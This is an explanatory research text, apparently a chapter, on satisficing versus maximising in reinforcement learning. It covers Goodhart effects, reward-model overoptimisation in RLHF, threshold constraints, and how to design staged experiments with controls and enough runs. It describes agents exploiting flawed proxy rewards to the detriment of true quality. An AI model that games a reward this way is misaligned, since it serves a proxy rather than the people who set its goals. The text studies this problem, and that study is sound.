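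Disordering potential measures how unpredictable an agent could make the future, whether by trying to or by malfunctioning. It is the highest possible entropy of the states that follow. If an agent can only choose between two buttons, each with a different and certain result, its disordering potential is log 2, or about 0.7. In a control room with 100 such buttons, it is log 100, or about 4.6. An agent that avoids high disordering potential would stay out of the control room unless its task required it to enter.

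The other criterion is how far the agent diverges from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. If people never respond to an order for paperclips by building a paperclip maximiser, this criterion counts heavily against building one.

A designer who can name a particular harm can add a limit on it to the goal. For example, the goal could require at least a 90% chance of finishing the task and at most a 1% chance of breaking anything. Such limits cover only the harms the designer thought of.

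Choices that depend on such criteria no longer depend on expected utility alone, so Turner and Tadepalli's general result doesn't apply to them directly. This doesn't prove the choices are safe, because a safety criterion is itself a proxy. Suppose 40% of the plans that meet a target are harmful, and a criterion rejects 95% of the harmful plans and none of the others. A random choice among the remaining plans is then harmful about 3% of the time. But if the agent searches thousands of plans for the one with the best safety score, it may find a harmful plan that the criterion wrongly scores as safe, just as the maximiser found the flawed arms.

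Dima and colleagues warn against fully optimising their criteria for a similar reason. They propose choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × risk), where β sets how much the risk score matters. If two actions have risk scores of 1 and 3 and β = 1, the agent takes the safer one 88% of the time. They add that random choice can be a useful safety measure in itself, because a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

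That last claim holds for the 1,000 arms, where few options were flawed. It fails if most ways to meet a target are harmful, as Turner and Tadepalli warn. Explicit criteria are more promising in that case, but there is little evidence for them. Dima and colleagues' numerical experiments measured how much computation their method needs but did not test whether the criteria prevent harm. Both criteria also use probabilities from a model of the environment, which a learning agent would have to estimate.

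### How often does pushing a proxy backfire?

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in small MDPs. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people optimise for it. The researchers generated gridworlds, trees and random environments with up to 512 states, gave each a true reward and a series of proxies progressively further from it, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure.

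In 19.3% of the 30,400 cases, the true return first rose and then fell. In the rest it didn't, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. The problem was also less severe for myopic agents, which give little weight to later rewards. A bandit learner's choices have no later consequences, so bandit results may understate how much damage a flawed reward does in a long task.

They explain this geometrically. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, and measure the difference between two rewards as an angle. At 0°, the rewards rank all policies in the same order. At first, the agent can move straight in the direction that raises the proxy, and if the angle is below 90°, the true return rises too. Eventually the agent reaches the limit of what is possible in the environment and has to turn in a direction that still raises the proxy but may lower the true return.

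This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most θ. Training should stop when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate, which is half the maximum for θ = 30°. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it also lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

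The designer has to know θ beforehand, and if the value is too small, the protection can fail completely. The researchers could calculate θ because they created both rewards. Their rule also isn't a satisficing rule with a fixed ℵ, since it depends on how fast the proxy is rising rather than how high it is. The study supports optimizing a proxy less hard in some cases, but it doesn't show where to set a target.

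### Thresholds on reward models

Language models provide more realistic evidence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model learns to produce answers that score well on a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second, "gold-standard" reward model in place of people. Continued optimisation against the ordinary reward model eventually lowered the answers' gold-standard scores. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still treats this as a central problem and advises developers to check the final system with held-out human judgements.

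Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested whether thresholds help. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures as a stand-in for true quality.

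As each reward rose, quality first improved and then declined. The researchers call the turning point the proxy point and used it as the threshold. They compared ordinary PPO with four variants:

- **At least the threshold:** stay as close as possible to the original model while both rewards reach their thresholds.
- **Exactly the threshold:** stay as close as possible to the original model while both rewards equal their thresholds.
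- **At most the threshold:** maximise the combined rewards without letting either exceed its threshold.
- **Targets only:** hit both thresholds, with no further objective.

The two variants that stayed close to the original model had the best quality over five runs each. The exact version did slightly better, possibly because the "at least" version let the intent reward drift past its threshold. The "at most" version was unstable.

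The weaker result for "targets only" fits the argument for explicit criteria, because that variant had no criterion for choosing among policies that hit the thresholds. The best variants used closeness to a trusted model, much like Dima and colleagues' default policy. But they also adjusted the weights on the two rewards during training, while "targets only" kept them fixed, so the weights may explain some of the difference.

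Moskovitz and colleagues didn't know these thresholds beforehand, so they found them by training other models and plotting the quality measure against the rewards. The two rewards interacted, so thresholds found for each reward separately worked less well than a pair found jointly. Moving the thresholds 10% in either direction made the results worse. When the thresholds were too low, quality levelled off early, and when they were too high, training went past the point where the rewards were useful.

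A later version searched for the thresholds during a single training run, saving a lot of computation, but it still had to query the quality measure. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that all their methods need some access to the true objective. A designer with that access could also stop ordinary training when quality starts to fall, though quality held up better with the thresholds when training ran three times as long.

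Later work still depends on true quality. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the same method to a reward model based on a language model, and again found the threshold by plotting scores against a gold model. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) takes its thresholds as given and defines them as minimum scores on learned reward models. If those scores are wrong, an answer can meet the minimum without being good enough.

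Caps on the reward have a different weakness. In Metoyer's experiment with artificial needs, a cap the designer chose in advance made solving the puzzle the best policy, but agents that could take a shortcut rarely learned to solve it.

It is also unclear how far the language-model results apply to long tasks. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) models RLHF as a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the situation and the complete answer as the arm. An answer doesn't change the next prompt, so Moskovitz and colleagues' experiment couldn't have shown an agent meeting its target by gathering resources or building a helper.

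### Satisficing while the model writes

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies thresholds without retraining the model. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, and requires others, such as harmlessness, to reach a minimum. For each new token (a word or part of a word), it does the following:

1. Take the ten tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. Estimate the final score on each reward if the answer continues with that token.
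3. Give more weight to any reward that would otherwise fall short of its minimum.
4. Choose the next token using the weighted scores, with a penalty for moving away from the base model.

The researchers had no harmlessness threshold in advance. To choose one, they generated 20 answers to each test prompt and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or more, on a scale from −36 to 0, to be harmless, so they set the threshold at −12. They used GPT-4's judgements in place of the true objective.

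With this threshold, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than that of MOD, a method that maximises a weighted mix of both rewards. MOD did better on harmlessness. A threshold should produce this trade-off if −12 is good enough, but GPT-4 rated up to a tenth of the answers above −12 as harmful. GPT-4 also judged the final results, so anything it tends to miss would affect both the threshold and the evaluation.

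The threshold applies to the expected score, so a very harmless continuation can make up for a harmful one. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, so an error in that reward can lead it to choose bad responses, as with any other maximiser, within the limits set by the thresholds and the penalty. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the question of whether satisficing reduces over-optimisation to future research.

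## Run a staged test of transfer

The claim that satisficing explores less is too vague to test because it doesn't specify the target, the maximiser used for comparison or the size of the reduction. A testable version might be that, with the target ℵ halfway up the attainable range, the satisficing rule settles on a policy in at least 20% fewer steps than an equally tuned maximiser.

The designer should decide before the first run which result would refute the claim. One way is to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the saving, the range of true savings that fit the data reasonably well. The claim holds if the whole interval is above 20% and is false if the whole interval is below 20%. If the interval includes 20%, the experiment needs more runs. The claim also needs a condition on quality, because an agent can settle very quickly by giving up immediately. For example, the claim could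 require the share of runs that end at or above ℵ to be no more than 10 percentage points below the maximiser's.

### Change one thing at a time

| Stage | Setting | What a new failure would point to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original bandit | A bug, or a fragile finding |
| 2 | The same bandit with shifted or rescaled rewards | A target tied to one reward scale |
| 3 | The same bandit with drifting rewards | Out-of-date averages |
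| 4 | A contextual bandit with a neural network | Errors in the network's estimates |
| 5 | A small MDP with values exact enough to check | Delayed consequences |
| 6 | The same MDP with a network | Network errors that spread between states |
| 7 | The same MDP and network with longer episodes | Errors that build up over time |
| 8 | An agent task with a step budget | A learned stopping rule, or something the small tasks left out |

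Stages 2, 3 and 4 each change one thing in the original bandit. Stage 6 combines many states with a network, after earlier stages have tested the rule with each separately. If the rule passes stages 4 and 5 but fails stage 6, the combination caused the failure.

A designer who skips to stage 8 and sees a failure can't tell which change caused it. A success is also hard to interpret, because errors can cancel. Suppose rewards in the new task are half as large as in the bandit, and the network overestimates every value by a factor of two. The agent's comparisons with ℵ then come out as they did in the bandit, until someone corrects the overestimates.

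*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) provides a precedent for this approach. It introduced bsuite, a set of small tasks that work like unit tests in software. In one task, the agent has to remember a single bit of information for N steps. An agent with a recurrent network did well up to N = 30 and no better than chance beyond that. The cause was easy to find because the limit matched the training setup, which sent error signals back through only 30 steps. A single test at N = 50 would have shown the failure but not its cause.

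Some of bsuite's tasks could serve as stages 2 and 4. One group multiplies rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100, and another task frames handwritten digit recognition as a contextual bandit. A full evaluation of DQN on bsuite cost under $6 in 2019.

The first test should have an outcome the designer is sure of. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for any new algorithm. For a satisficer, the test could be a bandit in which every arm is well above ℵ. If the agent keeps exploring there, either the code or the designer's understanding of the rule is wrong.

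### Three controls

The obvious control is a maximiser given the same tuning effort and compute. Patterson and colleagues give an example of a comparison without one. A DQN with settings copied from another task looked much worse at Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, than a supposedly new algorithm, but did far better once they tuned it for the game.

Equal tuning means each algorithm gets the same number of attempts. If the designer tries six values of the maximiser's only setting, a satisficer with two settings should get six combinations, not 36. The target counts as a setting if the designer adjusted it to improve the results, and so does β in BA-RVF.

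Even with equal tuning, the best of several versions will look better than it is. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which used language models to invent learning algorithms, therefore retested the winners of its search. On 7 of 9 tasks, they scored slightly lower than during the search. So the designer should choose settings on one set of runs and report results from another.

The second control is the same maximiser with a simple stopping rule, such as ending exploration once its average return over the last 100 episodes reaches ℵ. This agent has the same information about the target as the satisficer. If it saves as many steps as the satisficer, the saving comes from ending exploration at the target, and the satisficer's more elaborate rule adds nothing. Tsuboya and colleagues' comparison of RS² with DQN lacked this control.

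The third control picks at random among acceptable options. In a bandit, it draws from the arms whose true means are at least ℵ. In an MDP, the designer can train many agents, keep each policy that meets ℵ in a fresh test, and draw one of those. This control can't compete on speed, since the designer must first find out which options pass. It shows whether how a satisficer picks among passing options makes a difference, which matters most when the reward is flawed. In the earlier bandit with 1,000 arms, a random draw had a 5% chance of landing on a flawed arm, but Simple-Sat would have gone straight to one.

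### Several targets

Results from a single target can be misleading, so the test should use targets at about 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% of the attainable range. The range can run from a random policy's return to the best return the tuned maximiser achieves. If these are 20 and 120, the targets are 45, 70, 95 and 115.

The lower targets can distinguish a satisficer from a maximiser, but the highest can't, because only policies within 5 points of the best one reach 115. The highest target in the CartPole test of RS² had the same limitation.

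Comparing how many steps the agent saves at each target also helps to explain the saving. If the agent saves steps because it can stop at any policy that meets the target, the saving should shrink as the target rises and fewer policies qualify. If it saves steps because the target gives it information about how much reward is achievable, the saving should be largest for targets near the highest achievable reward. Adding one target that no policy can reach, such as 130, would show whether the agent falls back on maximising or explores forever.

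### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Satisficing regret | Add up the expected shortfalls below ℵ during learning | Satisficing rules |
| Root-mean-square error | Square the gap between average return and requested return at each target, average the squares, and take the root | Exact-target rules |
| Overshoot | Average the amount by which returns exceed ℵ | Detecting an agent that maximises whatever the target |
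| Steps to a stable policy | Count the steps until the agent's choices in a fixed set of test states stop changing | Exploration savings |
| True objective | Measure something that plays no part in the reward, the tuning or the choice of agent | Flawed rewards |

Root-mean-square error is a suitable measure for rules that aim for an exact target, but not for satisficers. With the four targets above, an agent that always earns 115 meets every target but has an error of about 43. An agent that earns 50, 70, 110 and 115 has an error of about 8.

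Runs that never settle should count as taking the full length of the experiment. Leaving them out would make a rule that settles quickly in some runs and never in others look faster than it is.

Regret against the best option can fail to distinguish a successful satisficer from random play. One bsuite task is a bandit whose arms give rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and its score rescales regret so that random play gets 0 and perfect play gets 1. A satisficer with ℵ = 0.5 might find the 0.5 arm and stay with it. Random play also averages 0.5, so the satisficer scores 0 even though it did exactly what its designer asked. Satisficing regret distinguishes the two because it stops growing for the satisficer but grows by about 0.14 per round for random play.

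Shinriki and colleagues chose ordinary regret partly to compare satisficers with Thompson sampling on one scale. That was reasonable for their halfway target, which only the best arm met, but it would be unfair to satisficers with a lower target. Satisficing regret, however, gives a maximiser no credit for finding the arm that yields 1. A designer should report both kinds of regret and the average return.

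The test should also measure the final policy, not the best one reached during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that some papers reported an agent's best score during training, while others reported its final score. One algorithm, CURL, seemed to beat another, DER, mainly because of this difference. When DER was scored the same way as CURL, it came out well ahead. Reporting the best score is even more tempting when the target is exact, because an agent whose return climbs from 0 to 100 passes close to every target in that range.

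A step budget can distort results too. Patterson and colleagues ran one algorithm on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, and ended episodes after 200, 500 or 10,000 steps. The short limit made the algorithm look much better and more consistent, because it limited how low the worst episodes could score. At stage 8, the designer should therefore report how many runs used up the budget.

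### How many runs

If a designer trains five agents and tests each on 1,000 episodes, she has five pieces of evidence about the training method, not 5,000. The episodes measure those five agents precisely but can't show how a sixth would turn out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, also treats each training run as the unit of evidence and warns that 200 test questions don't amount to 200 runs.

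For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a run meets ℵ, the number of runs needed in each group is about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test. Telling 0.7 from 0.6 takes about 353 independent runs per group, and telling 0.7 from 0.5 takes about 91.

Comparing average scores usually takes fewer runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives an example where scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. Detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 16 runs per group, detecting a gain of 0.03 takes 44, and detecting a gain of 0.02 takes about 99.

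Pairing can reduce these numbers. Both agents train on the same sequence of random environments, and the designer analyses the differences between their results, so a hard environment affects both equally. Patterson and colleagues advise using separate random seeds for the agent and the environment, because with one shared seed, two networks of different sizes draw different amounts of random numbers at the start and then face different environments.

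More runs don't always help, however. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compared networks with and without memory on grid puzzles. Its paired test needed 93 runs to detect a difference of 10 percentage points in how often the agents learned the task. But measuring the success rate of the network without memory to within 5 points would have required more than the 64 test maps it used, regardless of the number of runs.

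Small samples are most misleading when a few runs fail completely. In Patterson and colleagues' tests, about 5% of DQN runs on one navigation task failed this way. A sample of ten runs has a 60% chance of including no such failures, and would then make the algorithm look better and more reliable than it is. In *RLDISCOVER*, a program either solved Mountain Car or failed with a score of −200. It averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten.

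Studies of deep reinforcement learning commonly use only 3 to 10 runs. Agarwal and colleagues ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then checked how much the results varied in smaller samples of those runs. They found that reliable comparisons of median scores needed about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers assume are enough. When that many runs aren't feasible, they recommend reporting confidence intervals and the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the scores.

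The interquartile mean is a poor choice for a satisficer because it ignores the worst quarter of the runs. An agent that misses its target ℵ in 20% of runs could appear never to miss it. A performance profile works much better. It gives the share of runs that scored above each possible score, so a reader can look up ℵ and see how often the agent beat it.

If the designer only changes the target in an existing language model's prompt, there is no training run to repeat, and independent tasks can serve as the trials. The conclusion then applies to that model but not to others trained in the same way.

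### Whether small tasks predict large ones

The early stages are useful only if results on small tasks predict something about results on large ones. The evidence for this is mixed, and it is stronger for how methods rank than for the scores they reach.

*Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) used much smaller tasks to re-examine a well-known Atari study that had combined several improvements to DQN, and it broadly reproduced the study's main findings. Ten runs per task had been inconclusive, but the tasks needed little enough compute to run 100. The paper concedes that revisiting a finding is much easier than discovering it.

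*Atari-5* (2022) uses scores on five games to estimate an algorithm's score on the full Atari suite. The estimates fitted existing results well, but the paper warns that they may be less accurate for new algorithms or settings. A satisficer would be a new algorithm with an unusual pattern of scores, since it may stop improving at a similar level in games where maximisers get very different scores.

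A small task can also fail to reveal that a learning rule is missing a component. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2021) describes a program that searched for rules that did well on CartPole and found one without a discount factor. When the rules had to do well on Lunar Lander too, the program found the standard DQN rule, which includes the discount factor. Both searches reached the maximum performance on their training tasks, so the CartPole score alone could not show that the first rule lacked anything.

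The most relevant evidence comes from Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained agents of many sizes on two games and used the smaller runs to predict the larger ones. They tried to predict both each agent's average return and its Elo score, a rating based only on which of two agents does better on the same game level.

Elo was far easier to predict than average return. With ten times the compute, the Elo predictions were off by about 6 percentage points in win rate, and with 100 times, by about 11. In Craftax, a survival game, the formula didn't fit average return well even in the small runs.

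Small runs may show which of two rules will be ahead in a larger run, but they are less useful for testing a target, because ℵ is a level of return and the small runs predicted levels badly. Zheng and colleagues note that Elo gives little information about absolute performance where rewards have a meaning of their own. They also studied each game separately and used a single learning algorithm, so their results don't show that a small task predicts a different, larger one.

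The ranking of two networks can even change more than once as compute increases. In Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at one level of compute, did worse than it with three times as much, and did better again with ten times as much. The researchers think this happened because the agents switched from fighting enemies to finding the entrance to a dungeon, which let the smaller network reuse its capacity. Stage 7 should therefore include at least three episode lengths.

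Results for language-model agents fit the same pattern. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared the value of different kinds of additional training data, such as new environments or more recorded attempts. The ranking by value was the same in all 21 settings, but the sizes of the effects varied.

None of these studies tested a satisficing rule. Patterson and colleagues doubt that rankings from a few environments are very informative about others, but expect explanations of why an algorithm behaves differently to carry over better. The small stages are therefore worth running even if their numbers don't carry over. The designer should measure the attainable range again at each stage and treat a pass as grounds for trying the next one.

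### An example from claim to verdict

Suppose a team wants to train a simulated warehouse robot that earns points for deliveries. The team has a bandit rule that stops exploring once one option's estimated value reaches ℵ. It adopts the claim from the start of this section, with a saving of at least 20% and the condition on quality. The numbers below are invented.

In a pilot, the saving varies between pairs of runs with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. To distinguish a true saving of 30% from the 20% threshold, the team needs 7.84 × 30²/10², or about 71 pairs. It runs 100, which gives confidence intervals of about ±6 points.

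| Stage | Saving in steps | Runs that meet ℵ (satisficer, maximiser) | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bandit | 41% | 98%, 99% | Holds |
| Shifted rewards, with ℵ converted | 41% | 98%, 99% | Holds |
| Drift, steps to settle again | 34% | 93%, 95% | Holds |
| Contextual bandit with a network | 32% | 94%, 96% | Holds |
| Small MDP with exact values | 30% | 95%, 96% | Holds |
| Same MDP with a network | −4% | 95%, 96% | Refuted |

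The team also tries the other targets in the small MDP with exact values. The rule saves 43% of steps with a target at 25% of the range, 13% at 75%, and 1% at 95%. This suggests that the rule saves steps by accepting any of several good policies.

At the next stage, the saving disappears, although almost every run still meets the target. In the logs, on a scale from 0 to 100 with ℵ = 50, the agent earns about 60, but its network estimates the best action at only 35, so it keeps exploring after it has met the target. The earlier stages make other explanations less likely, since the rule worked with a network in the contextual bandit and with many states in the small MDP.

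The team tests this explanation by replacing the estimated value with the average return over the last 100 episodes. In 100 new pairs of runs, the saving is back to 27%. But the control, a maximiser with a plain stopping rule, saves 26%, and the interval for the difference runs from −5 to 7 points. This is to be expected, because the repaired rule is almost the same as the control.

The saving stays near 25% when the team makes the episodes two, four and eight times as long. The reward does not include damage to parcels, and the satisficer and the maximiser cause about the same amount of it, so there is no sign that the target protects against a flawed reward.

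The full warehouse simulation is so resource-intensive that the team can run each agent only 50 times. The satisficer meets ℵ in 60% of its runs and the maximiser in 70%. The interval for this 10-point difference is about ±19 points, so the satisficer could be anywhere from 29 points worse to 9 points better. The team would need about 353 runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of 10 points.

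The team concluded that the original claim fails once a network estimates values in an MDP. The narrower claim that an agent can save about a quarter of its steps by exploring only until its measured return reaches ℵ does hold in the small MDP, up to the longest episodes. An ordinary maximiser can save steps this way too. The team does not yet know whether the narrower claim holds in the full warehouse.
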